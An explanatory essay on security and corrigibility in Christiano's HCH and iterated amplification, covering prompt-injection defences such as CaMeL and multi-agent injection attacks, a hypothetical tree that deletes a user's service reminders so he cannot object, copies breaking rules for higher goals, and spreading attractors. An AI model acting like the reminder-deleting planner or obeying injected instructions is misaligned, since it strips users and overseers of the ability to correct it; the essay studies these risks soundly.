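Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on a person, and k⁰ the complexity below which questions are too simple to split. Christiano hopes that kᴬ > k⁰. Suppose, for illustration, that kᴬ is 60 bits and k⁰ is 25. The tree can then keep splitting a question until every piece is below 60 bits, where by definition there are no attacks. If kᴬ were 20 bits, some attacks would be too simple to split, and the method would fail.

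When this restriction works, the simplest attack on the tree is more complex than the simplest attack on a person. Designers could then build a new tree in which every node is such a tree, and repeat this until nobody could find an attack. Each round would have to multiply the difficulty of finding an attack, because adding a fixed amount each time would take far too many rounds.

All of this depends on subquestions being simpler than the questions they come from. Suppose every question has N subquestions, and that subquestion Q′ could come from any of the parent questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on. Half of all draws are subquestions, and someone who has drawn one of these parents picks Q′ with probability 1/N. Therefore

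µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

Q′ is simpler than its actual parent Q if µ(Q′) > µ(Q). The inequality guarantees this when

µ(Q) / (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) < 1/2N

The left-hand side is the chance of guessing the parent correctly from the subquestion alone. With N = 16, this chance must be below 1/32, or 2⁻⁵, so the subquestion must discard about 5 bits of information about its parent.

Christiano's example of a subquestion is "When did this happen?", which could come up when someone asks whether an event caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. In Hugh's tree, node B's question about the yearly cost of a £6,000 used car could come from someone with a failing old car, a new driver, or a commuter comparing a car with the train. The security argument therefore depends on subquestions losing context. If a subquestion explains the tree's exact purpose, the argument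 doesn't guarantee that it is simpler than its parent.

The minimum context each subquestion must discard also grows with the number of helpers. With 100 subquestions per node, as in Ought's example, it is about 7.6 bits. Discarding barely more than the minimum makes progress slow, because for N = 16 complexity is certain to fall only by the number of bits discarded beyond 5. Reducing a question from 100 bits to 27 takes eight levels and about 4.3 billion nodes at the bottom if each subquestion discards 15 bits. If each discards 6 bits, it takes 73 levels and more nodes than there are atoms in the observable universe. Even with iterated amplification, a model would have to learn what this tree does.

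Christiano wrote that there was "no way" this was the right definition of complexity, though he expected that a better one could be found. He thought a better definition would probably need a network of questions in which every small cluster links mostly to questions outside it, so that subquestions don't keep leading back to the same few parents. The definition he used also doesn't determine how complex attacks are, so he had to estimate that separately.

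### Two words or thirty-eight

Christiano felt "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ questions contain no attack on a careful researcher who knows about the dangers, and "pretty unsafe" assuming this of 10³⁰. He didn't know where between those numbers attacks would begin. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders treats the numbers as sizes for the set of inputs a low-bandwidth overseer may read, and converts them into words, letters and pixels. The table gives the longest input that fits within each limit if every combination of words, letters or pixels is allowed. The last row instead gives Saunders's estimate for ordinary text.

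| Kind of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-case letters | 5 | 21 |
| Words from a vocabulary of 1,000 | 2 | 10 |
| Words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Words of typical English text | 10 | 38 |

The last row doesn't fit well with the others. Ordinary English is more predictable than random words, so more of it should fit within the same limit. But ten words within 10⁸ possibilities allow only about six choices per word, or 2.6 bits, which is more plausible for a letter than for a word. If Saunders used a figure for letters by mistake, the range is 10 to 38 letters, or about two to eight words, which agrees with the rest of the table.

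Udell says Christiano's limit for guaranteed safety is a sentence of about six common words. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10¹⁸ six-word messages, and a vocabulary of 10,000 allows 10²⁴. Both numbers are far above 10⁸ and fall in the range where Christiano was unsure. Even "I cut my finger off" is one of 10²⁰ possible five-word messages from the larger vocabulary. Six words are within the safe limit only if we use Saunders's doubtful figure for typical text.

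However, the designers can limit the number of inputs without limiting their length. They could permit only 100 million chosen sentences, including long ones such as "What does the sentence WORD1 WORD2 WORD3 WORD4 WORD5 claim?"

Christiano thought it would be easy to test 10⁸ random questions for attacks. Someone who tries a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week gets through about 250,000 a year, which he rounded down to 200,000. At that rate, ten people would need 50 years to test 10⁸ questions. Christiano guessed that people actively looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random testing would, which would cut the time to between five years and 18 days. Even without this speed-up, 500 people could finish in a year, so his claim is reasonable for a well-funded project. Testing 10³⁰ questions is infeasible, since ten people would need 5 × 10²⁰ years even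 with the full speed-up.

A large tree could still encounter attacks after passing the test. If 10⁸ random questions contain no attack, testers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 10⁸ of all such questions are attacks. The tree with ten levels has 1.1 billion nodes, so it could encounter about 33. It would be safer to fix a list of 10⁸ permitted inputs and test every one. The testers would also need a way to recognise a successful attack, because a person who has turned against the task might hide the change.

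### Replacing Hugh with a table

If a node can receive only 10⁸ different inputs, Hugh could answer each of them once, which would take about 500 working years at 30 seconds per answer. A program could then look up his answers. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a huge tree of lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that a tree of low-bandwidth overseers could.

The table improves security because nobody can persuade it, and the designers can find any bad answers by reading its entries. Christiano saw such a table as a simple core for reasoning that would make the system easier to analyse. If amplification worked well, he thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that it would use a core people understood rather than a messier one learned from people.

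But the designers then have to solve difficult problems in advance. Saunders's list includes how to split tasks into tiny pieces without losing too much ability, what exactly corrigibility means, and how to reason about philosophical questions such as which decision theory is correct. A high-bandwidth overseer could read a summary of a difficult decision and might choose well without a theory. Hugh might also notice a strange request that nobody had warned him about. A table contains only the common sense already in its answers, and it can't use know-how that depends on seeing the whole, as the translation example showed. Another problem is who should write the rules behind those answers.

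Dai worried about flaws in meta-execution itself. Splitting a task into subtasks is like writing a program, so people can make mistakes when they do it. If the parser in the example overlooked the word "not", the tree would report that "The clutch will not fail soon" predicts a repair. An attacker could exploit this mistake without persuading anyone. Christiano had already acknowledged that his method removes only weaknesses that come from the human, and that those introduced in training a model would remain.

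A corrupted copy could also corrupt the node above it by spreading an attack over several short messages, although Udell hoped that tight limits would stop an attack from spreading. If a node reads 16 replies, each from a set of 10⁸, there are 10¹²⁸ possible combinations, vastly more than the number Christiano considered unsafe. The limit therefore has to apply to everything a node reads before it answers. If all 16 replies are "yes" or "no", they have 65,536 possible combinations, so a total limit of 10⁸ allows only about 1,500 different questions.

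A commenter on Saunders's post suggested using a high-bandwidth tree only once, to write the table, which would expose the tree to fewer inputs than running it for every task. Another commenter objected that if an attack had corrupted the tree, the table could contain the same attack and corrupt the people checking it. One reply was that a tree of 10¹⁵ nodes might be large enough to write a good table but too small to be likely to encounter an attack, even if a tree of 10²⁰ nodes would probably fail.

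Christiano first proposed using meta-execution for security in 2016. He later added a note that the basic approach still seemed plausible, but that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". He gave no reason in the note. He had also expected that even if meta-execution worked, it would be hard to tell whether it made the tree more secure. A reader who later searched for discussions of meta-execution and security amplification found only one passing reference in three years.

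### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Computer security researchers have built systems on a similar principle to protect language models from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A *privileged* model makes plans and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A *quarantined* model reads that text but can't use tools. Its answer goes into a variable, which works like a pointer in meta-execution. The privileged model can decide where the variable goes without seeing what it contains, and an ordinary program fills in the value.

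CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, takes this further by having the privileged model write the whole plan as a computer program. Suppose Hugh asks it to email his garage for a quotation, using the address in his records. The plan is to read the records, have the quarantined model find the address, and send the email. If a page in the records contains an instruction to delete all of Hugh's files, the quarantined model may be fooled, but it can't add a step to the plan.

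It could still return a stranger's address instead of the garage's. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL deals with such changes to data. CaMeL labels every value with its source and who may read it, and checks these labels against a set of rules before using a tool. For example, a rule might forbid sending private records to an address that came from untrusted text.

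CaMeL gives weaker protection than Christiano wanted. The quarantined model may read the entire attack and fall for it, so CaMeL only limits the damage, whereas meta-execution is supposed to prevent any copy from falling for it. CaMeL also trusts the user's request and shows all of it to the privileged model, so it would not protect HCH from Dai's outsider, who sends in an innocent-looking question. The privileged model also has to write its plan before the quarantined model reads the untrusted text, which makes it hard to change course in response to the text's contents.

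This last restriction makes many tasks difficult. *AgentDojo* is a set of 97 office, banking and travel tasks with attacks hidden in some of the material. In *Twin Agent* (2026), Hu, Jacob and colleagues found that the model Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 61.9 per cent of the tasks without protection and 30.9 per cent with CaMeL. They gave CaMeL fewer attempts at each plan than its designers had, but the original result was also only about 35 per cent. A survey, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), described CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected system, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

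### Letting a little information through

Some later systems let a small amount of information reach the planner. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025), the quarantined model may output only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. For example, a shopping agent receives two scores from 0 to 10 for each customer review, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The input set for each review is therefore only 121 possible messages.

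Hu and colleagues instead allow hints of limited length in ordinary language. One model reads everything and sends the hints to a second model, which carries out the task without ever seeing the untrusted text. A detector also blocks suspicious hints. The table compares these approaches with CaMeL in percentages.

| Approach and task | Tasks completed without defence | Tasks completed with defence | Successful attacks without defence | Successful attacks with defence |
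|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | 61.9 | 30.9 | 41.5 | 0.0 |
| Numbers and fixed choices, shopping | 21.8 | 22.4 | 31.7 | 0.0 |
| Numbers and fixed choices, arranging meetings | 90.0 | 91.0 | 63.0 | 0.0 |
| Numbers and fixed choices, fixing software bugs | 68.3 | 45.0 | 98.9 | 0.0 |
| Hints of up to 100 characters, fixing software bugs | 61.2 | 62.5 | 97.0 | 0.0 |

Limiting messages to numbers and fixed choices does very little harm when a few facts are enough, such as the times when someone can meet. It does much more harm when the task is to fix a bug that a user has described in detail, because the planner learns the type of bug and which lines of code look suspicious, but not what the user wrote. Jacob and colleagues also point out that an attacker can still pass on false information. For example, a dishonest review could produce a perfect score without containing any instruction.

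Short hints avoided the loss in bug fixing, but they are far less restrictive than anything Christiano proposed. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³ possible hints of 100 characters. When Hu and colleagues varied the limit between 50 and 200 characters, longer hints made the system more useful and easier to attack.

They also tried to break the 100-character version. One program searched for hints that would persuade the second model to do something harmful, and another attack forced the first model to copy those hints word for word. No hint worked in a single step, but over whole tasks the attack succeeded in 11 of 232 cases, or 4.7 per cent. This fits the worry that repeated short messages can succeed where one fails. Hu and colleagues consider the failures random, because none of the 11 attacks succeeded again when they reran each five times. Even if every rerun had a 4.7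 per cent chance of failure, all 55 would be safe about 7 per cent of the time, so the result is compatible with a small random risk. Voting could reduce such a risk, but a tree of a billion nodes would need the risk to be far smaller.

### Safe agents in an unsafe tree

The result most relevant to HCH concerns agents that give each other subtasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) protected each agent in such a group with CaMeL and found that the group as a whole was still vulnerable. In one test, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database to email the information to someone else. The top agent correctly kept the database text in a variable, but then inserted it into its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as a trusted request from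 the top agent and sent the extra email.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any such hierarchy with at least two agents and one source of untrusted text has this weakness. Their solution is to split every message into instructions and variables. The receiving agent's planner reads the instructions, while anything derived from outside text stays in the variables, which the planner can use but not read. A program blocks any message whose instructions depend on outside text. This is close to passing pointers between nodes in meta-execution.

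Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the solution on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo and averaged the results for five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without protection, 0.2 per cent when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and never with the two-part messages. On a separate set of industrial tasks, protecting the agents separately lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points, and the two-part messages lowered it by another 3.2. The two strongest models lost only 13.4 points and a further 0.85, so the loss may continue to shrink as models improve. One of them, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack in the test without protection, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attacks designed for a particular model could still succeed.

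CaMeL checks each use of a tool only when the plan reaches that step. Nikolaou and colleagues add a program that checks the whole plan before it runs. It can enforce rules about the order of events, such as requiring the security team's approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If a plan breaks a rule, the program shows the planner a sequence of steps that would break it, and the planner tries again. The check sometimes rejects a safe plan, and it can detect only the kinds of harm that someone has written a rule for.

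## Two harmless questions that add up to a dangerous search

A tree can also work against its user without receiving a hostile message. In Christiano's example, one node asks "What does the user want?" and gets back a description of the user's values. Another node then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" A helpful assistant might well ask either question. But the description will be wrong in places, and together the questions make the tree search for whatever behaviour best fits it. Christiano wrote that he would then have produced incorrigible behaviour "by accident, after taking innocuous steps".

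Suppose Hugh lets the tree manage his car for a year and gives it access to his email. The top copy asks what Hugh wants, and another copy reads his old messages and answers "to drive 8,000 miles a year as cheaply as possible, with little bother". The top copy passes this down and asks for the best plan. Many copies suggest plans, and others score them against the description. Although every copy is trying to help, the winning plan skips the yearly service and deletes the garage's reminders before Hugh sees them, because reminders bother him and might lead him to spend money.

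Skipping the service might just be bad advice, but deleting the reminders takes away Hugh's chance to object. Saunders described the general problem in a discussion with Christiano. Let V\* be the tree's approximation of the user's values, V. A strong search may find that the user would correct the tree if he knew it was maximizing V\*, and that the result would then score worse on V\*. The best plan according to V\* would then keep him from finding out.

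### Picking the best of 1,000 plans

Suppose the copies compare 1,000 plans whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each plan's score is its true value plus an independent error with the same distribution, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring plan scores about 4.6. Since values and errors vary equally, on average half of any score is error. The top-scoring plan is therefore worth only about 2.3, while the plan with the highest true value would be worth about 3.2.

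This is disappointing but not dangerous. The winner is still much better than an average plan, and a larger search finds a better one. With a million plans, the winner scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4.

The outlook is worse if the errors have heavier tails, meaning that very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose one plan in 10,000 exploits a gap in the description of what Hugh wants, which adds 20 to its score and nothing to its value. Among 1,000 plans, there is a 90 per cent chance that none exploits such a gap, and the winner is worth about 2.1 on average. Among 100,000 plans, about ten do, and one of them will almost certainly win because the best ordinary plan scores only about 6. The winner is then worth about 1.1 on average, so searching a hundred times as many plans leaves Hugh worse off. If the errors follow a power law, the winner's average value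 falls back towards 0 as the number of plans grows.

Even this may be too optimistic, because it assumes that plans exploiting a gap are no worse than average. The plan to delete the reminders scored well partly *because* it stopped Hugh from interfering.

### Asking the second question differently

Saunders asked whether the tree would be safe if it had a good enough model of the user or searched less hard. Christiano thought that asking what is best according to a set of values is never robustly corrigible, even with a very good model and very mild optimization. He would rather have the node ask what it should do *given that* V is its best guess about the user's values. A copy that gets this question has a reason to check with Hugh before deleting anything, because the guess might be wrong and Hugh is available to correct it.

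Dai had assumed that the description of the user's values would already include uncertainty, and wondered whether Christiano's version was just ordinary value learning, in which an AI estimates what people want and acts on the estimate. Christiano answered that uncertainty isn't enough. A copy should work backwards from V to a plan, but also notice that something is wrong if one of the steps is to make sure "this meddlesome human" can't stop it. He said he didn't know exactly what the overseer should do to be corrigible, and he expected that a tree taking this care would need to be larger to perform as well.

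This is an awkward admission, because HCH was supposed to get its good judgment from the person. Christiano accepted that for this problem the person must not only be sensible but also understand which kinds of optimization cause trouble. He thought a paranoid person might conceivably manage it already, but he was hopeful mainly because he expected progress on the theory. In a comment on Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), he agreed that if corrigibility is a useful concept, nobody has defined it precisely yet.

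### A bureaucracy in which nobody sees the whole

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a more general objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He asked why good parts should make a good whole. He compared this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling symbols to produce fluent Chinese replies. Searle argued that the room doesn't understand Chinese because the person inside doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks a whole can understand things its parts don't. But then the person inside also has no influence over the room's replies, so their taste in food couldn't affect an order for dinner.

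Christiano had described to Yudkowsky a tree of people who live for a single day and pass around each other's phone numbers, with no idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". In his view, people's good intentions apply only to what they understand, so if the tree understands something that none of them does, their intentions don't carry over to it.

He tested this with an example from machine learning. Suppose each copy starts the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. Could enough of these copies invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks? The Hessian is a table of second derivatives that describes how the network's error f curves as its weights change. For a network with a million weights, the table has a trillion entries. The method avoids writing it out, because it needs only the product of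 the table H and a direction v, which it can estimate from the slope of the error at two nearby points:

Hv ≈ (∇f(w + εv) − ∇f(w)) / ε

Someone who learned algebra this morning can do the subtraction and division but won't know what the result is for. Yudkowsky chose this method because he knew of no everyday comparison that explains it well enough for an engineer to use it. He expected that the copies could succeed only by running a program they didn't understand, like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. Even if they were free to depart from the program, they wouldn't know when to intervene, because they couldn't tell whether it was using the method for good or evil.

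Yudkowsky considered Christiano himself "reasonably aligned" and thought a civilization of long-lived Christianos could do nice things, so his objection isn't that the people are untrustworthy. He was much less hopeful about people who live for one day, especially if they are less able than Christiano. He wasn't sure that a system of one-day people with IQs of 90 would ever invent the wheel.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that the tree has no outside measure of success. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could improve by searching ahead and learning from the results because the rules of the game determine who has won. A network that only refines its own evaluations of a position can improve only as far as those evaluations allow. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected that people, even with little time each, would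 eventually reach good enough answers.

### What Christiano conceded

Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures and doesn't appear by magic. His plan was to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing harmful optimization, and repeat. His argument doesn't rely on the claim that good parts always make a good whole. He agreed that aligned agents can still carry out unaligned optimization, and that "then we're back to square one". The two-question example therefore directly threatens his plan.

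A commenter objected that there is obviously pressure towards misalignment, since even employees often pursue their own interests. Christiano answered that he aimed to remove that pressure but hadn't claimed to have done so. He also thought human employees were a poor comparison, because humans evolved to pursue their own interests. But copies of Hugh have the same evolutionary history, even if they share the same interests. Christiano listed several pressures that still worried him, including people's deliberate efforts to make the system competitive and patterns that spread through the tree by selection.

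Another commenter thought the outcome depended on how long each person works, and found it plausible that 100,000 scientists with a week each could match one scientist with a year. But ten million scientists with ten minutes each (about 190 years of thought in total) probably couldn't match one scientist with a week unless they acted as what Dai called human transistors. Someone with a week can spend a day or two learning what the others have found and then build on it, but ten minutes is too short for that. Their knowledge would therefore exist only in the pattern of messages, where nobody could judge whether it was safe.

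Christiano replied that people can divide up knowledge as well as work. One copy could deal with constraint A and another with constraint B, while a third reasons about "the theory that satisfies both" without knowing either in detail. He saw a different risk in replacing flashes of insight. A tree could do this with a brute-force search that generates many solutions and checks each one, but a powerful search might find something that fools the checkers. This happened with the 1,000 plans, where the search favoured those with large errors. Christiano hoped to make the checking secure by giving it far more computing power than the search and splitting it into safe steps. A third commenter thought this just shifted the problem to the strategy for combining the steps, which would be as hard to make safe as aligning an AI in the usual way.

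Ordinary companies are some evidence against Yudkowsky's view. One reader noted that companies do things no employee could do alone and are usually only moderately misaligned, because the executives have a fairly good idea of what is going on. But executives have years to learn this, while the top copy of Hugh has fifteen minutes.

Christiano wanted to settle the disagreement with experiments. In 2018 he thought there was a good chance people could learn to split tasks like inventing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces without acting as transistors, and he expected good demonstrations within one or two years. When a commenter asked about them two years later, Christiano replied that progress was much slower than he had hoped, even on physics problems he considered easier. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 did something far harder, but they didn't have to work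 from fragments.

### If someone could check every step

In a comment on Zhu's FAQ, Yudkowsky argued that preventing dangerous searches by inspecting each step of the tree's reasoning is as hard as the original problem. If you knew which properties of single steps add up to an intelligent and corrigible whole, you could build a safe AI directly out of such steps. He compared the tree to a government in which voters elect people slightly smarter than themselves, who then do the same, and so on up to the top. A longer chain doesn't help if the voters don't know how to keep a politician honest.

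Christiano agreed that the ability to check steps this way would solve the alignment problem, but he didn't agree that it would make the tree unnecessary. You might know which ways of thinking are safe without knowing which are effective, and an AI built from the safe ones could be hopelessly inefficient. This is a good reply, because iterated amplification is partly a way of making slow but safe reasoning faster. But he admitted that combining agents without introducing incorrigible optimization was "tricky", and said he would be very happy if that turned out to be their whole disagreement.

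Yudkowsky also thought that deference is unnatural for a mind. He compared it to believing that 51 is prime. Because 51 is 3 × 17, a mind that gets better at arithmetic will keep finding reasons to give up the belief. Similarly, a planner that gets better at planning will keep finding that its plans go more smoothly if nobody can interrupt them. The copies managing Hugh's car discovered this when they scored the plan to delete his reminders.

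### Three pictures of the person's job

Whether a person would notice the danger depends partly on what we imagine the person doing. Saunders described three possibilities involving a worker called Bob and a team of AI safety researchers led by Alice. Mechanical Turk, in the first row of the table, is an online marketplace for small jobs.

| Picture | Who decides how to split a question | Reasons to trust the tree |
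|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk worker | Bob, using common sense in the short time he has | Bob means well and thinks like a human, and others can read his messages |
| Lookup table | Alice's team, which writes subquestions for 100 million possible questions in advance, with simple code to combine the answers | The team's knowledge of AI safety, proofs about the system, and tests |
| Overseer's manual | Bob, following a manual that Alice's team wrote | The same, plus experiments on how people like Bob use the manual |

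In the third picture, Bob is a compressed version of the table. Saunders compared him to a translator. Nobody could write down the German for every possible ten-word English sentence, but people can learn to translate any of them.

Saunders thought the first picture was an incomplete argument for safety. Including Bob might make the system safer than a computation without people, but Saunders would find it hard to trust such a tree as it grows, because it might hand control to an unsafe process, deliberately or by accident. In the two-question example, Bob would receive a description of someone's values and a request for the best plan. He would have no reason to refuse, and someone monitoring his messages would see only a reasonable question. In the other two pictures, Alice's team can consider that question in advance and tell Bob to treat the description as a guess.

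### Rules that let a copy refuse

Udell proposed giving the person a rulebook before recording any examples of their work. It would include the rules already mentioned, against open-ended computer searches and questions about decision theory, and a rule to refuse political questions. A model trained on these examples should learn to follow the rules too.

In Udell's notation, the original tree is a function fₙ from questions Q to answers A. The new tree is a function f′ₙ from Q to A\*, which contains every answer in A plus the message "I can't explore that question while remaining safely aligned." Udell accepted that f′ₙ would be less capable because it returns this message for many questions that fₙ would try to answer.

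The refusals would have to be rare, or copies would have to find ways to work without the missing answers. Suppose any refusal stops the whole tree, and each copy wrongly refuses one harmless question in a hundred. Ought's tree of 10,101 copies would then almost never produce an answer. For a 90 per cent chance of an answer, each copy could wrongly refuse only about one harmless question in 100,000.

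Some refusals would also mean losing useful help, even if the tree worked perfectly. Dai asked whether people would have to give up the tree's help with moral and social progress, since so much of it is political. Udell thought they would have to do without it at least at first, because people reason so badly about politics. In Udell's plan, the tree would help build a second, more powerful aligned AI, which could help with politics later.

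### Who has to think of the rules

Dai pointed out that Saunders's lookup table removes one reason people had been optimistic about Christiano's approach. The researcher Daniel Dewey had hoped that an AI that learned to reason from humans could cope with unexpected problems, without depending on researchers "to notice and formally solve all critical problems of reasoning" before anyone built it. If Alice's team has to put every solution into a table, the scheme does depend on researchers in that way, and Dai thought a manual did too, to the extent that Bob simply follows it.

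Saunders partly agreed, but thought a person with a manual could still catch some mistakes. If a question contains a typo, Bob can work out what it means, while a table might have no entry for it. Alice's team could make the table more robust by adding misspelled versions of every question and 1,000 questions that check whether something has gone wrong. These extra entries wouldn't help with the two-question example, because neither question contains a mistake. Saunders concluded that writing the table might be easier than finding a complete formal theory of safe reasoning, but would still be difficult.

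Udell answered the same objection by arguing that rulebook writers don't have to foresee each danger. They can rule out whole areas and accept a less useful tree. This works better for political questions, which people can usually recognise, than for searches that favour errors. The ban on open-ended computer searches wouldn't have stopped the plan for Hugh's car, since each copy might think of one plan in an ordinary human way. The harm came from choosing the plan with the highest score.

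### Reasons to break a rule

A commenter on Udell's proposal doubted that the copies would always obey the rules. Suppose someone asks HCH for the capital of France, and the copies know that answering "42" will save the world and that any other answer will doom it. A good person would answer "42", and so will HCH if it faithfully imitates that person. This is a more extreme version of Collman's question about bananas. A rulebook has the same problem, since a good person would break almost any rule to save the world.

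The training examples may not include a situation with such a strong reason to break the rules. Some models trained on them would obey in that situation and others wouldn't, and the designers can't tell from the examples which kind they have. The commenter also thought a reason to disobey could appear suddenly. A tree might have none until somebody asks for the last piece of information needed to build a very powerful AI, when its answer could affect everyone.

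Udell replied that the first system needs only to be a meek research assistant, which answers even badly chosen questions and leaves it to people to build something better. The commenter had no objection to such an assistant, but hadn't seen an argument that the scheme would produce one. HCH is supposed to be safe because it imitates a trusted person, so if the designers want it to be meeker than that person, they need another reason to think it is safe. Programs could reject answers that stray from the task, but the copies would still have the person's motives and might look for a permitted way to communicate "42". Udell agreed that it would be hard to get models to learn the right behaviour for such cases, and had come to think that the scheme needs very powerful tools for inspecting models.

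### What a rule would have to forbid

Even perfectly obedient copies would need a rule that covers the two-question example. Forbidding the second question's exact words wouldn't help much, because "Which plan scores highest on this list?" starts the same search. The rule also can't forbid all comparisons between options, because then the tree couldn't tell Hugh whether to repair his car.

Even if the rule limited how many plans each copy may compare, the whole tree could still search far more. If each copy compares ten plans and passes the best one up, three levels can choose from 1,000 plans and ten levels from ten billion. A useful limit would therefore have to apply to the tree's total search, which no single copy can see.

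Another commenter suggested hard constraints on what the system may do, instead of a goal to maximize. For instance, the rulebook could forbid the tree to delete Hugh's messages. That would stop this plan, but the search would move on to the next best one, which might mark the reminders as read or ask the garage to stop sending them. To cover all of these, the rule would have to forbid any plan that does well by making it harder for Hugh to notice and correct a mistake. Applying that rule would require an understanding of corrigibility that Christiano said nobody had yet.

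The copies would also have to remember that the list of Hugh's wishes is only a guess. Repeating this in every subquestion adds context, which weakens Christiano's security argument for letting each copy read only a few words. Alice's team could put the reminder in the manual instead, so that every copy knows it in advance. But a copy that receives only the question "Which of these ten numbers is the largest?" can't tell that the numbers are scores for plans, or that the plans are for Hugh.

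## A second tree that checks the first for harmful patterns

Someone who could read the whole record of the tree's work would see that the ten numbers were scores for plans, and that the winning plan deleted Hugh's reminders. In 2019, Christiano proposed having HCH inspect its own records. Some ways of asking and answering questions get people to repeat them, and this worried him more than any one plan. The danger grows with the tree, and in a very large tree the ways that spread best may take over.

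### A habit that protects itself

Suppose one copy of Hugh ends a subquestion with "Please state your assumptions". This is useful, so some of the copies who read it add the same request to their own subquestions. Another copy writes "Please state your assumptions and ask your helpers to do the same", which spreads further. A third copy adds that answers without stated assumptions aren't worth reading. Copies who adopt this version ignore replies from anyone who has dropped the habit, including replies that criticise it. This version therefore survives best, even though none of the copies meant to protect the habit.

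Small differences in a habit's appeal can greatly change how far it spreads. If every copy sends ten subquestions and each reader repeats the habit with probability 0.2, the habit reaches an average of two copies on the next level and 512 copies nine levels down. At a probability of 0.3, it reaches 19,683. To affect the tree's answer, the habit must also be passed back up. If each copy passes it on 90 per cent of the time, it survives nine steps about 39 per cent of the time.

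Christiano expected such selection among 10¹⁰⁰ people to be much stronger than the evolution that produced humans. He feared that some patterns might become "powerful incorrigible consequentialists", acting as if they had a goal and resisting correction. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how the copies work. A tree of that size with ten subquestions per node has only about 100 levels, so if everyone sends all their subquestions at once, a habit has about 100 generations to improve on its way down. If Hugh instead reads each reply before writing the next subquestion, a habit can go up and down many times, and one chain of influence can pass through nearly every copy in the tree.

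Language models that share a memory could have a similar problem. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers models that scheme, or secretly work against their developers, only in certain contexts. Ideas that spread between instances could make such models scheme in many contexts. But its author expects selection among written memories to be generally weaker and more benign than selection during training.

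### Patterns that repair themselves

Charlie Steiner, another writer on alignment, thinks attacks are a misleading picture of what could go wrong in HCH, since an attack usually needs an adversary who searches for it, and a small change can ruin it. Steiner worries more about *attractors*, which are small sets of messages such that a person who reads one will write another from the same set. If reading very sad text reliably makes Hugh write very sad text, then very sad text is an attractor.

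When a message strays a little from a good attractor's pattern, the reader's ordinary habits bring the next message closer to it again. Steiner expects strong attractors to look like ordinary human nature "turned up to 11". They might include a way of framing a problem, an emotional tone, a convincing argument for working on something else, or a joke so funny that everyone has to share it.

Most of these aren't harmful in themselves. Steiner worries that they spread because of human psychology and not because they help answer the question, so they will probably make the answers worse. He illustrates this with a scene from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, in which Harry tries to use time travel to find the two prime factors of 181,429. He plans to open a note from his future self, test the pair of numbers on it, and send back the next pair if they are wrong. Only the right pair should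 make a consistent loop. But the note reads "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME", and Harry is so alarmed that he copies it out and sends it back. This loop is also consistent, but it doesn't give him the factors.

Conversations between language models have shown something like an attractor. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a May 2025 report on its tests of the model, describes open-ended conversations between two copies of the model. In 90 to 100 per cent of these, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had moved on to themes such as cosmic unity. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation. Anthropic had not trained the model to do this and saw the same tendency in other Claude models.

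A free conversation is a poor model of HCH, where each copy has a task and sends only a few messages. Anthropic's tests with assigned tasks or roles are more relevant. The assignments helped, but about 13 per cent of those conversations still ended up in the same state within 50 turns. The theme was also easy to notice, whereas a shared way of framing a question might be mistaken for good sense.

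A commenter argued that strange attractors can't be a special objection to imitating people, because if faithful imitations of alignment researchers would end up in one, the researchers presumably would too. Steiner answered that a person who continues working tomorrow remembers far more than a message can hold, and that HCH consists of copies with a single psychology. The commenter suggested imitating a group of people and giving each round enough time to learn the earlier results. This would reduce both differences, though Steiner thought they would be harder to remove from iterated amplification than from direct imitations of people.

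Steiner was most pessimistic about philosophical questions. If Hugh is stuck in an unproductive frame of mind, every new copy starts in it too. He could ask the tree for anything that might change his mind, but attractors would be the ideas most likely to reach him through many layers of copies.

### Two questions about every transcript

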